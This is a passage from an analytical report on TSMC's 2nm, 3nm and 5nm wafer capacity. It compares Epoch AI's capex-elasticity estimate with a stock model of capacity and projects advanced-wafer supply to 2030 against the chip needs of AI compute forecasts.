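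TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien said at the company's technology symposium in May 2026 that its 2nm capacity would grow at a compound rate of 70 percent a year through 2028, the Taipei Times reported. TSMC is ramping up 2nm production at five fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung this year.

The statement and the press report are fairly consistent. Growth of 70 percent a year from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would give about 117,000 by the middle of 2027, compared with the 110,000 in the report.

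What 70 percent means for 2028 depends on whether it applies to year-end capacity or to the capacity available over a whole year:

year-end: 90,000 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028

whole year: 0.54 million × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 1.56 million wafers in 2028, or 130,000 a month

The second result is much lower because 2nm capacity was small for most of 2026. If the whole-year reading still holds and yearly 2nm capacity more than doubles in 2027, as TSMC now forecasts, it would grow by less than 45 percent in 2028.

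Such rates are normal for a new node, because it starts from nothing. To see what a node adds to the total, one has to weight its growth by its share of existing capacity:

growth of total = sum of (each node's share × that node's growth)

The next table applies this to the previous section's estimates for TSMC's capacity at 5nm and newer nodes.

| Node | Share in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Contribution to total growth |
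|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | 12% | 133% | 16 points |
| 3nm | 40% | 33% | 13 points |
| 5nm | 48% | 0% | 0 points |
| All three | 100% | | 29% |

3nm capacity grows only a quarter as fast as 2nm capacity but adds almost as many wafers. The same 1.3 million additional wafers would increase TSMC's capacity across all nodes by about 7.5 percent, or less if TSMC keeps closing older lines.

TSMC converts some 5nm lines to 3nm, so counting only the growth of the newest nodes also overstates how much supply has increased. A node's growth rate falls quickly as it matures. By 2027, 2nm would make up more than a fifth of the three-node total, and another year of 133 percent growth would require about 1.7 million more wafers.

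### Output by quarter

Capacity plans do not show how many wafers the fabs process. Epoch AI estimates output for each quarter from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Its world figures combine TSMC's production with that of the other manufacturers.

| Quarter | TSMC 3nm | TSMC 5nm | World, both nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 72,000 | 347,000 | 466,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 139,000 | 370,000 | 566,000 |
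| Q3 2024 | 201,000 | 363,000 | 626,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 300,000 | 453,000 | 837,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 244,000 | 442,000 | 762,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 302,000 | 533,000 | 927,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 332,000 | 617,000 | 1,055,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 400,000 | 576,000 | 1,085,000 |

TSMC's 3nm output rose more than fivefold in these two years, while its 5nm output rose by two-thirds. Together they grew 2.3-fold.

The growth rate also depends on the dates compared. World output was 53 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, but only 30 percent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. Much of the growth in the yearly total had already happened during 2024, when quarterly output rose by 80 percent. The 30 percent figure better reflects the pace at the end of 2025, and it is close to the 31 percent growth for 2026 implied by the press figures if 5nm output stays level.

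The estimates of 3nm output are close to the reported capacity, as expected if the lines are running full. An output of 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025 is about 133,000 a month, slightly above the 120,000–130,000 in the press report. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of 385,000 is about 128,000 a month.

TSMC shipped 3.96 million wafers in total in the last quarter of 2025, 3 percent fewer than in the previous quarter, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that its 3nm output rose by 20 percent that quarter. The 5nm and 3nm nodes together made up about 25 percent of shipments, up from 22 percent a year earlier.

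These estimates account for Samsung and Intel only through the share that Epoch AI assumes for TSMC. Epoch AI's central assumption leaves about 380,000 wafers for all other manufacturers in 2025, and its full range of assumptions leaves between 180,000 and 610,000.

Because the share is the same in every quarter, the world total changes in proportion to TSMC's output and would not reflect a successful ramp at Intel or a decline at Samsung. A large error is unlikely to change the total much while both companies remain so small, but it could matter by 2028 if Samsung's Texas plant fills with orders. If Samsung's yields stayed low, a wafer count would still overstate its output of working chips.

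## The elasticity estimate of wafer growth

TSMC's output of advanced wafers has recently grown by 30 percent or more a year, while its total capacity has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2014. A forecast to 2030 requires an assumption about how wafer growth responds when spending grows faster. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in wafer production that goes with a one percent change in capex, from TSMC's record and applied it to much faster growth in spending.

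### From TSMC's record to a forecast

Epoch AI started from two growth rates for 2014 to 2023, about 15 percent a year for TSMC's capex and 8 percent for its wafer capacity. The capacity figure comes from 8.18 million wafers in 2014 and roughly 16.5 million in 2023:

(16.5 ÷ 8.18)^(1/9) ≈ 1.08

Using the previous section's figure of 16.0 million for 2023 would lower the result only slightly, to 7.7 percent.

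Epoch AI then assumed that production is proportional to capex raised to a fixed power:

wafers = constant × capex^elasticity

With an elasticity of 1, doubling capex doubles wafer production. With an elasticity of 0.5, it raises production by about 41 percent. Epoch AI did not calculate the power itself. It reasoned that if capex growth rises by some factor, wafer growth rises by the same factor:

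wafer growth = (8 ÷ 15) × capex growth

In the main case, capex grows 50 percent a year, to match the growth TSMC expected in AI server demand. The formula then gives wafer growth of 27 percent. For capex growth of 30 to 70 percent, it gives wafer growth of 16 to 37 percent.

The exact version of the rule uses logarithms, because growth compounds:

elasticity = ln(1.08) ÷ ln(1.15) ≈ 0.55

wafer growth factor = (capex growth factor)^0.55

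| Capex growth per year | Wafer growth, Epoch AI's shortcut | Wafer growth, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8% | 8% |
| 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 27% | 25% |
| 70% | 37% | 34% |
| 100% | 53% | 46% |

The shortcut overestimates wafer production when capex grows quickly. It starts from a fixed power, under which doubling capex multiplies production by 1.46, however long the doubling takes. With the shortcut, the multiplier rises with the speed of growth, from 1.46 when capex grows 15 percent a year and doubles in five years, to 1.50 at 50 percent a year and 1.53 when capex doubles in a single year. Over six years of 50 percent capex growth, the shortcut multiplies wafer production by 4.1 and the fixed power by 3.8, a small difference next to the other uncertainties.

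An elasticity of 0.55 makes the more ambitious compute forecasts harder to meet. Several require AI wafer production to grow by 40 percent a year or more. Once AI's share of wafers stops rising, total advanced production would have to grow that fast too, which would require capex to grow by at least 84 percent a year. At that rate, TSMC's annual capex would rise from about $62 billion budgeted for 2026 to more than $1 trillion within five years.

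### The wafer stock to 2030

Epoch AI concluded that leading-edge production would grow by 5 to 20 percent a year, and did not use the 27 percent in its model. It did not show how it got those limits. At an elasticity of 0.55, they correspond to capex growth of about 9 and 39 percent. Epoch AI treats its ranges as 80 percent intervals, so it gave wafer growth above 20 percent only about a one-in-ten chance.

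To estimate the starting rate, Epoch AI applied its revenue method to the last quarter of 2023 and got about 50,000 3nm wafers and 130,000 5nm wafers a month, or 2.2 million a year in total. Press reports at the time put 3nm production at 60,000–70,000 wafers a month. To allow for such differences, the model uses a range of 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month for the two nodes combined.

The result is a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030. A simple sum lands near the middle of that range. If production starts at 2.2 million in 2024 and grows 12 percent a year, the seven years to 2030 add up to:

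2.2 million × (1.12⁷ − 1) ÷ 0.12 ≈ 22 million

Most of the width of the range comes from the starting rate. Raising it from 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month multiplies the total by 3.3, while raising growth from 5 to 20 percent multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

Epoch AI expected about 20 percent of these wafers to go to data-centre GPUs. The 71,000 wafers it counted for H100s in 2024 were only about 3 percent of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production. For GPUs to take a fifth of the cumulative total of 22 million by 2030, GPU wafer production would have to grow by a little over 70 percent a year, reaching more than 40 percent of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2030.

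Epoch AI also gave an upper bound, which assumes that TSMC uses all its capacity at 5nm and newer nodes to make GPUs from 2024 until 2030. In that case, 10 to 37 million wafers would hold 280 million to about 1 billion H100-sized dies, at 28 dies per wafer. Epoch AI calculated that this would raise the largest feasible training run from 10²⁹–5×10³⁰ FLOP to 10³⁰–2×10³¹ FLOP. The low end rises tenfold but the high end only fourfold, probably because GPUs already use a large part of the wafers in the high case.

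In the main model, wafer production only sets a ceiling on GPU production, which otherwise grows by 30 to 100 percent a year. Epoch AI found that this ceiling made little difference by 2030, so an error in the elasticity would have barely changed its 2024 conclusions. Such an error would matter much more now, because AI chips are taking most of TSMC's 3nm output.

### Other periods and methods

Two end points always fit a power law exactly, so they can't show whether the law is right. The next table therefore repeats the calculation using the yearly figures from the previous section, with one correction. The 4 percent capacity growth shown there for 2021 was planned, and TSMC later reported 7 percent for 2021 and 9 percent for 2022. This raises 2021 capacity from about 13.5 to 13.9 million wafers and leaves the other years unchanged.

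| Data | Elasticity | Wafer growth if capex grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2014–2023 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Yearly figures, 2014–2023 | 0.58 | 26% |
| 2014–2022 | 0.46 | 20% |
| 2015–2023 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Trend through all years, 2014–2023 | 0.41 | 18% |
| Capex 2014–2021, capacity 2016–2023 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 2020–2025 | 0.34 | 15% |
| 2014–2025 | 0.52 | 23% |
| 2014–2026, using TSMC's plans | 0.40 | 18% |
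| Wafers shipped instead of capacity, 2014–2025 | 0.41 | 18% |

Most of these estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, which looks high because its period ends just after the 2022 peak in capex. The 2026 row is provisional. 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that TSMC had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach its budget.

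Epoch AI's rule describes wafer production, but its data measure capacity. TSMC used its full capacity in 2014 but left about a quarter idle in 2023, so the elasticity for 2014–2023 is only 0.32 when measured by shipments. If the period ends in 2022, when TSMC shipped 15.3 million wafers, the elasticity is 0.46.

Over shorter periods, the elasticity varies too much to be a fixed property of chipmaking. Between 2014 and 2018, capex grew 3 percent a year and capacity grew 10 percent, for an elasticity of 3.8. Between 2022 and 2024, capex fell while capacity rose, so the elasticity is negative. A fab that opens in a year of flat spending still adds wafers, whereas the power law implies that production would stay flat. The long-run estimates look stable partly because they average over these episodes.

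### Which way the flaws push

The elasticity estimate is too high if it leaves out the delay between spending and production. Matching capacity to capex from two years earlier lowers the elasticity to 0.40. The delay also affects the forecast, because applying an annual growth rate from the first year counts the new wafers too early.

Some of TSMC's capacity growth came from higher productivity at existing fabs rather than from new spending. In mid-2014, TSMC raised its forecast of that year's capacity growth from 10 to 11 percent, mainly for this reason. Attributing that growth to capex also makes the elasticity too high. The error could be large in years when total capacity grows by only a few percent.

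Inflation has the opposite effect. Capex is measured in nominal dollars, so part of its historical growth only covered higher equipment prices. If those prices rose 3 percent a year, real capex grew by about 12 percent a year instead of 15, and the elasticity of wafer production to real spending is 0.70. If prices keep rising at 3 percent while nominal capex grows 50 percent, wafer production grows by 30 percent instead of 25. But if a rush of orders makes equipment prices rise faster than that, wafer production grows by less than 30 percent.

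Including packaging in capex biases the estimate only if packaging's share of the budget has changed. TSMC says the share has risen, which would make the estimate slightly too low. If the share spent on making wafers fell from 95 to 85 percent over the nine years, spending on wafer production grew by 13.6 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for total capex, and the elasticity is about 0.60. If packaging's share keeps rising, growth in total capex will overstate growth in the money available for wafers over the forecast period.

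Combining old and new nodes biases the elasticity estimate for advanced wafers in two opposite directions. Growth in TSMC's total capacity understates recent growth in advanced wafers, as explained in the previous section, which makes the estimate too low. But a dollar spent on 2nm now buys fewer wafers than the average dollar spent since 2014, which makes the estimate too high. The first effect has been stronger lately, so the estimate is probably too low overall.

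It is also unclear which way relying on one company biases the estimate. TSMC has been careful not to overbuild, and a bolder company might have added more wafers. But Samsung and Intel have not turned their advanced fabs into comparable sales, so including their capex could well lower the number of useful wafers per dollar.

The largest uncertainty comes from applying the elasticity to spending growth of 50 percent a year. TSMC's capex grew faster than that in 2021, from $17 billion to $30 billion, but it has never grown that fast for several years in a row. Shortages of machines and skilled staff would make the estimate too high. Sustained growth could also make it too low, because new fabs would soon outnumber old ones and capacity would then grow nearly as fast as spending, less any rise in the cost per wafer.

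### The higher elasticity in SEMI's forecast

SEMI's June 2025 forecast avoids several of these problems. It covers the whole industry, counts only capacity at 7nm and newer nodes, and compares it with spending on equipment for advanced processes. SEMI expected capacity to rise by 69 percent between 2024 and 2028 and equipment spending to rise by 94 percent:

ln(1.69) ÷ ln(1.94) ≈ 0.79

At that elasticity, spending growth of 50 percent a year would raise wafer capacity by 38 percent a year. (SEMI's rounded totals of 850,000 and 1.4 million wafers a month imply growth of 65 percent and an elasticity of 0.75.)

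However, this is a forecast, and its cost assumptions look optimistic. Equipment spending from 2025 to 2028 adds up to about $169 billion, using SEMI's yearly growth rates and assuming equal growth in the two years for which it gives none. For the planned increase of 550,000 wafers a month, that is about $310 million per 1,000 wafers a month. IBS's estimate for a whole 2nm fab implies roughly $450 million for the same capacity, if equipment makes up 80 percent of the cost. SEMI expects most advanced equipment spending to be for 2nm and newer nodes, with their share rising from about three-quarters ($19 billion) to more than four-fifths ($43 billion).

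If all $169 billion were spent on capacity at the higher cost, it would add about 377,000 wafers a month. Capacity would rise by 44 percent rather than 69 percent, and the elasticity would fall to 0.55, which matches Epoch AI's figure by coincidence. Some of the money will go to cheaper 3nm capacity, but the calculation shows how much of the gap between the two elasticities could come from the assumed cost of 2nm capacity.

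SEMI has also revised its spending forecast. In October 2025, it expected spending on all 300 mm equipment, including memory, to reach $116 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, according to Circuits Assembly's *SEMI Forecasts $374B in 300mm Fab Equipment Spending*. Its 2026 update raised those figures to $133 billion and $151 billion, according to BriefGlance's *Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending to Surge Past $150B in 2027*. The elasticity of 0.79 comes from a forecast made before either revision.

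### What happened after the forecast

Epoch AI later estimated that the world produced 3.2–3.5 million 5nm and 3nm wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, which allows a first check on its range of 5 to 20 percent. The 2024 estimate of 2.2 million covers only TSMC, so comparing the two directly exaggerates growth. The utilisation row below divides TSMC's shipments by its capacity for 2023 and for the later period.

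| Adjustment | Growth |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million to 3.2–3.5 million, unadjusted | 45–59% |
| Counting only TSMC, at 90% of world production | 31–43% |
| Per year, over about 15 months | 23–32% |
| Per year, after removing the rise in utilisation | 14–23% |

The 2.2 million figure uses data from the last quarter of 2023, and the 15 months run from that quarter to the middle of the later period. If TSMC's share of world production was 85 or 95 percent, yearly growth before the utilisation adjustment could be as low as 18 percent or as high as 38 percent.

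The last row assumes that utilisation rose at the same rate on TSMC's advanced lines as on its other lines, which nobody outside the company can confirm. TSMC's utilisation rose from about 75 percent in 2023 to about 82 percent in the later period. Without that rise, growth would have been close to the top of Epoch AI's range instead of well above it.

Newer data suggest faster growth. Epoch AI now estimates that TSMC made 2.24 million 5nm and 3nm wafers in 2024, almost the same as its original estimate, and 3.45 million in 2025. That is an increase of 1.2 million wafers, or 53 percent. Excluding the company-wide rise in utilisation between those years, the increase is about 36 percent.

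New equipment can't easily account for all of this growth. TSMC's total capacity grew by only about 0.5 million wafers in 2025, so the other 0.7 million must have come from fuller lines, from older capacity that TSMC converted or replaced, or from errors in the count. The clearest case is 5nm, where monthly output rose by 90,000 wafers between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. TSMC's first Arizona fab, planned for 20,000 wafers a month, could explain at most about a fifth of that. Some of the rest may have come from TSMC sharing capacity between nodes. Capacity that moves from 7nm to 5nm appears as growth in this count, even if TSMC bought most of the machines years earlier. Converting a line from 5nm to 3nm lowers the count, because both nodes are included and the converted line makes fewer wafers.

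Epoch AI's method counts price rises as extra wafers, which is a problem by 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, and 3nm made up 33 percent of its wafer revenue (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). If wafers still bring in about 85 percent of TSMC's revenue, as Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 imply, a price of $20,000 per wafer gives 218,000 3nm wafers a month. The reported capacity in the second quarter was only 160,000–175,000 a month. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's January call mentions growth of about 20 percent in average wafer prices. Raising the 3nm price by that much lowers the estimate to about 182,000, which is plausible for lines running above their rated capacity.

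The power law predicted far too much growth in total capacity, the quantity it was derived from. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that TSMC's spending plans for 2025 were in line with the historical trend of 15 percent, but capex rose by 37 percent in 2025. Given the spending that TSMC has since reported or planned, capex doubles between 2023 and 2026. An elasticity of 0.55 then implies 48 percent more capacity, but TSMC's total capacity rises by only about 9 percent. Epoch AI's range for advanced wafers, by contrast, turned out too low. Much of the overestimate for total capacity comes from the delay between spending and production, and the capacity bought in 2025 and 2026 won't give a fair test of the power law until about 2028.

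Epoch AI's projected stock of 10 million to about 37 million wafers by 2030 now looks too cautious. The world produced about 6.3 million 5nm and 3nm wafers in 2024 and 2025 combined. The press figures for TSMC's 3nm and 2nm lines suggest about 5.0 million more in 2026 and 6.5 million in 2027, assuming steady 5nm output and a 90 percent market share for TSMC. Cumulative production would then pass the bottom of Epoch AI's range by the end of 2026. If annual production stayed at its 2027 level through 2030, the total would reach the top of the range.

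AI is also taking its share of those wafers sooner than Epoch AI expected. If SemiAnalysis is right about AI's use of 3nm in 2026 and 2027, AI chips will account for about 21 percent of all advanced wafers made from 2024 through 2027, even without counting AI chips made on 5nm in the last two of those years. Epoch AI's forecast was about 20 percent by 2030, although it covers only data-centre GPUs.

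TSMC's earlier spending shows why a fixed elasticity missed this. With a two-year delay, a rule that ties wafer growth to capex growth predicts the 2023 to 2025 increase from the change in capex between 2021 and 2023. Capex was about $30 billion in both 2021 and 2023, so the rule predicts no increase. But $30 billion a year was still enough to equip new 3nm lines.

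## Wafer capacity to 2030 under different rates of spending growth

The alternative to an elasticity is to treat capacity as a stock that each year's spending adds to. Capacity growth then depends on how much the company spends and how much capacity it already has.

### Capacity as a stock

The stock model is a single line of bookkeeping:

K(t) = K(t−1) − R(t) + I(t−L) ÷ c(t−L)

K(t) is capacity in year t, in wafers a year. R(t) is the capacity that the company closes or converts that year. I is capex, and c is the capex needed to add capacity for one wafer a year. L is the lag in years between spending and production. If c is $30,000, then $30 billion of capex adds capacity for a million wafers a year, whether spending rose or fell in the year it was spent.

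The closest published equivalent is in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, which tracks the world's stock of computing power rather than wafers. Each year, investment adds to that stock in proportion to hardware efficiency (the computing speed that a dollar buys), which corresponds to 1 ÷ c. Depreciation removes about 30 percent of the stock each year. Fabs depreciate much more slowly, since TSMC still runs processes that are decades old.

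*GATE* also makes new hardware more expensive when buyers expand quickly. In the mildest version of its formula, doubling the amount added relative to the existing stock doubles the price premium. Epoch AI considers steeper versions more realistic, partly because fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production.

Older models of the chip industry also let capacity build up over time. *A system dynamics model of the semiconductor industry development in Taiwan* (Chen and Jan, 2005) treats the industry's growth as a long accumulation of capital, skills and production capacity. Wu's 2008 MIT thesis, *Modeling the semiconductor industry dynamics*, projects demand, fab costs and the schedule of new fabs together. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm described a model he was developing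 for SEMATECH, an American chip research consortium. He wanted investment in the model to depend on expected returns, and new capacity to arrive after a delay.

Commercial analysts often work in the opposite direction. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Fab Equipment Model* starts from planned wafer capacity and works out which machines the fabs must buy through 2028.

The 2008–2009 downturn is a good test of the two approaches. Chipmakers cut capital spending by 29 percent in 2008 and another 40 percent in 2009, or 57 percent in all, and closed many older lines, according to Electronics Media. An elasticity of 0.55 implies a fall in capacity of more than a third. Capacity fell by 6 percent in 2009, the largest drop on record. In a stock model, a spending cut reduces additions to capacity, and capacity shrinks only if closures exceed those additions.

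### What the trends since 2014 imply

If capacity grows by a steady 8 percent a year, the yearly additions must also grow by 8 percent. Epoch AI's figures have capex growing by 15 percent over the same period, so the cost per unit of capacity must have risen:

1.15 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.065, or about 6.5 percent a year

Now suppose capex grows by 50 percent a year and the cost keeps rising at 6.5 percent:

1.5 ÷ 1.065 ≈ 1.41

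The yearly additions then grow by 41 percent a year. Capacity eventually grows at that rate too, because after enough years recent additions make up nearly all of it. This is well above the 25 percent growth that the elasticity gives.

Capacity grows much more slowly at first than the elasticity implies, because the first additions are small next to the existing stock. If capacity is 100 at the end of a year on the 8 percent trend, that year's addition was 7.4. With no closures and no lag, the next five annual additions are 10.4, 14.7, 20.7, 29.2 and 41.1. Capacity therefore grows by 10, 13, 17, 20 and 23 percent and reaches 216. Under the elasticity, it grows by 25 percent every year and reaches 305.

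If spending takes two years to add capacity, the faster growth comes later. Capacity grows by 8 percent in each of the first two years, from money the company has already spent, and then by 10, 13 and 17 percent, which takes it from 100 to 170 over five years.

Even without a lag, capacity growth in the stock model passes 25 percent only in the sixth year, and total capacity overtakes the elasticity result only in the eleventh. By then capex would be more than 80 times its starting level. The higher long-run growth rate is therefore of little use for a forecast to 2030.

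It may also be too high. The 6.5 percent figure assumes that TSMC's additions grew by 8 percent a year, but those additions were slightly smaller in 2019–2025 than in 2014–2018. Capex per net wafer added rose from about $10,000 to $35,000, which is roughly 23 percent a year between the midpoints of the two periods.

That rate overstates how fast building costs rose, partly because some of the later spending went into fabs that hadn't opened yet. Comparing only the newest nodes gives a lower figure. The Arizona comparison and the IBS estimates together imply that a wafer of 2nm capacity costs about twice as much as a wafer of 5nm capacity. Those nodes entered production almost six years apart, so the cost rose by 12 to 14 percent a year. If costs rise by 13 percent a year and capex grows by 50 percent, capacity grows by 33 percent a year in the long run. If costs rise by 23 percent, capacity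 grows by 22 percent, slightly less than the elasticity implies.

### Both models run to 2030

The following calculations are illustrations with round inputs, not published forecasts. They start from TSMC's actual capex, including $62 billion for 2026, instead of a steady trend. From 2027, capex is assumed to grow 15, 25, 30 or 50 percent a year.

In October TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for capex beyond 2026. 张 reports that analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion, the average in a Bloomberg survey, to $90 billion at UBS. Bank of America expects $83 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. These forecasts imply growth of 21 to 45 percent in 2027.

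For all nodes, both models start from 17.5 million wafers in 2026. The elasticity model uses an elasticity of 0.55 with no lag, as Epoch AI did. The stock model uses a two-year lag and a cost of $35,000 per wafer for money spent in 2022, rising by 6.5 percent a year. That cost already accounts for closures, so R is zero.

The advanced columns cover TSMC's 5nm and newer nodes. Both models use fixed estimates of 4.5 million wafers for 2026 and 5.8 million for 2027, since the fabs for them exist or are nearly finished. After that, the stock model assumes that three-quarters of capex goes to advanced capacity. This capacity costs $40,000 per wafer for money spent in 2026, midway between the IBS estimates for 3nm and 2nm, and the cost rises by 6.5 percent a year.

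| Capex growth per year from 2027 | All nodes, elasticity | All nodes, stock model | Advanced, elasticity | Advanced, stock model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23.8 million (8%) | 22.9 million (7%) | 7.4 million (13%) | 9.6 million (21%) |
| 25% | 28.6 million (13%) | 23.4 million (7%) | 8.4 million (17%) | 10.0 million (22%) |
| 30% | 31.2 million (16%) | 23.6 million (8%) | 9.0 million (19%) | 10.2 million (22%) |
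| 50% | 42.7 million (25%) | 24.5 million (9%) | 11.4 million (26%) | 10.9 million (25%) |

Each cell gives capacity in wafers a year in 2030, with the average yearly growth from 2026 in brackets.

In the stock model, faster spending growth makes little difference to wafer capacity by 2030. With a two-year lag between spending and capacity, TSMC's spending after 2028 adds nothing by 2030, so only two years of faster growth count. Raising capex growth from 15 to 50 percent a year adds 7 percent to total capacity in 2030 and 14 percent to advanced capacity. Under the elasticity, the same change adds 79 percent to total capacity and 55 percent to advanced capacity.

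The elasticity result for all nodes at 50 percent capex growth is hard to believe. It requires TSMC to add about 25 million wafers of capacity in four years on total capex of $756 billion. That is $30,000 per added wafer, even if every dollar spent through the end of 2030 bought working capacity immediately. TSMC spent more than that per net wafer added from 2019 to 2025. Giving the elasticity a two-year lag doesn't make the result much more believable, because the calculation then includes the large capex increases of 2025 and 2026 and still reaches 41 million wafers.

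At 15 percent spending growth, by contrast, the elasticity predicts too few advanced wafers because it gives too little weight to the already high level of spending. It adds only 1.5 million between 2027 and 2030, although TSMC's 2026 budget alone should pay for about 1.2 million.

In the stock model, advanced capacity grows about three times as fast as total capacity because it receives most of the spending and starts from a much smaller base. Advanced capacity is also a better guide to output than total capacity. Flamm noted that plants near the technological frontier ran at 90 to 97 percent of capacity between 1997 and 2001, when demand was strong. In the 2001 downturn, the newest lines still ran close to full, while slightly older ones fell to 70 to 80 percent.

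### The inputs that matter most

The result for advanced wafers depends most on the cost per unit of capacity. With capex growing 25 percent a year, the table gives 10.0 million wafers in 2030. If all the new capacity were 2nm at the IBS cost of $46,700 per wafer, the result would be 9.4 million. At $30,000, close to the cost of the Tainan 3nm fab, it would be 11.3 million.

TSMC's recent additions look even cheaper, though it probably can't keep adding capacity at that cost. It spent roughly $29 billion on advanced processes in 2025, and its advanced capacity should grow by 1.3 million wafers in 2027. Assuming a two-year lag between spending and capacity, that is about $22,000 per added wafer. If that cost rose by only 6.5 percent a year, TSMC would have capacity for about 13 million advanced wafers in 2030, growing 30 percent a year. But part of the 2027 increase comes from converting 5nm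 tools and filling cleanrooms that TSMC had already built, and some of the spending on machines falls in the 2026 budget.

The 25 percent case gives 10.7 million wafers with a one-year lag between spending and supply, and 9.1 million with a three-year lag. Wei's statement that the 2026 budget is meant for supply in 2028 and 2029 fits a lag of two to three years. A shorter lag is possible where a cleanroom is already ready for machines.

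The share of capex that buys advanced capacity may be below TSMC's range of 70 to 80 percent. According to 钛媒体, Bank of America found that 56 percent of the $41 billion the board approved in November was for expanding and upgrading advanced wafer lines, the highest share since 2022. Using 56 percent for the whole budget lowers the result to 8.9 million wafers. But if the 56 percent leaves out buildings, which are about a fifth of a fab's cost, including them would raise the share to about 70 percent, the low end of TSMC's range.

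Two other inputs have smaller effects by 2030. If costs rise by 13 percent a year instead of 6.5, advanced capacity reaches 9.7 million wafers. If TSMC converts half its 5nm lines to 3nm, it loses about 0.3 million wafers, because each converted line makes about a third fewer. Over a longer period, the yearly rise in cost becomes one of the most important inputs.

Memory makers are an extreme case of spending that adds few wafers. SEMI expects their spending on 300 mm equipment to rise 29 percent to $52 billion in 2026 and 11 percent to $57 billion in 2027, according to EMSNow. Yet SEMI expects their capacity to rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Much of the money presumably goes to upgrading existing lines to denser processes, which fit more memory on each wafer. If TSMC spent more of its budget on such upgrades, both models would overestimate its wafer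 growth.

### Other projections of capacity

SEMI's newest industry forecast, the *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), is much closer to the stock model than to the elasticity. It projects that spending on 300 mm fab equipment will grow 31 percent in 2026, then 16, 12 and 18 percent in the next three years, doubling between 2025 and 2029. It projects that capacity will grow 7 percent in 2026 and about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, within the 7 to 9 percent that the stock model gives for all TSMC nodes. The agreement is only rough, because SEMI also counts memory fabs and every other chipmaker.

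SEMI has raised its forecasts of equipment spending much more than its forecast of capacity growth. In October 2025 it expected $120 billion of equipment spending in 2027, and its latest growth rates imply about $173 billion, 44 percent more. Its forecast for 2029 rose from $172 billion in April (SEMI, 2026) to about $228 billion. Its forecast of capacity growth rose only from 7 percent a year in June 2025 to about 8 percent. A lag between spending and new capacity would explain part of the difference, and higher costs or more upgrades could explain the rest.

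SEMI also expects equipment spending to fall by 6 percent in 2030. With a two-year lag, that wouldn't slow capacity growth until 2032.

In the stock model, advanced wafer capacity grows 21 to 25 percent a year, well above the 14 percent that SEMI forecast before TSMC's budget jumped. SEMI's total also includes 7nm capacity, which is growing little if at all.

Focus Taiwan also reports that TSMC plans to expand 2nm capacity by 70 percent a year through 2028. If that figure refers to year-end capacity, it supports the higher rate, because 2nm alone adds about 1.1 million wafers in 2028, close to the 1.2 million that the stock model adds for all advanced nodes. If it refers to capacity over the whole year, 2nm adds much less, and the table is too optimistic unless 3nm makes up the difference.

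Dean's rate of 1.25x a year after 2027 is at the top of the stock model's range for advanced wafers. Some informal forecasts use about 1.3x, which requires either a cost per wafer as low as TSMC's in recent years or both a lag of about a year and capex growth near 50 percent.

### The wafers that AI forecasts need

On all four spending paths, advanced capacity grows more slowly than AI wafer production does in the more ambitious forecasts. The forecast in *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, requires AI wafer production to grow about 70 percent a year, and TSMC's guidance on AI revenue implies growth of 41 to 53 percent. Until 2030, though, AI can make up the difference by taking a larger share of wafers. How much that share can rise depends on how many wafers AI already uses.

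If the number of AI wafers grew 70 percent a year from Epoch AI's count of 383,000 in 2025, it would reach 5.4 million in 2030, a little over half of the 10.0 million advanced wafers in the 25 percent case. But the broader estimate by Chiam and colleagues implies about 1.2 million AI wafers in 2026. From that base, AI would use all 10.0 million by 2030 at 70 percent annual growth, and between half and two-thirds of them at 41 to 53 percent.

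Current growth is near the top of what the forecasts assume. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To match that, wafer use would have to grow about 85 percent a year if compute per wafer rises 1.35x a year, or 39 percent if it rises 1.8x, as it may have recently.

TSMC's packaging plans also point to a rising AI share. 정 reports that the company is considering CoWoS capacity of 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, compared with 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 55 percent a year, more than twice the rate for advanced wafers in the stock model. Larger packages will use some of the added capacity without needing more processor wafers.

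The slower forecasts don't require AI's share of advanced wafers to increase. Europe 2031's projection requires AI wafers to grow by about 15 percent a year, and advanced wafers grow faster than that in every row of the stock model.

After AI's share stops rising, keeping AI wafers growing 40 percent a year takes capex growth of about 49 percent a year in the stock model if costs rise 6.5 percent a year, or 58 percent if they rise 13 percent. Under the elasticity, it takes 84 percent. But the stock model's lower rates are enough only after several years of such growth, when most capacity is new. For that to happen by the early 2030s, chipmakers would have to start raising their spending at that pace in 2027 or 2028.

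## Whether chipmakers will keep raising their spending

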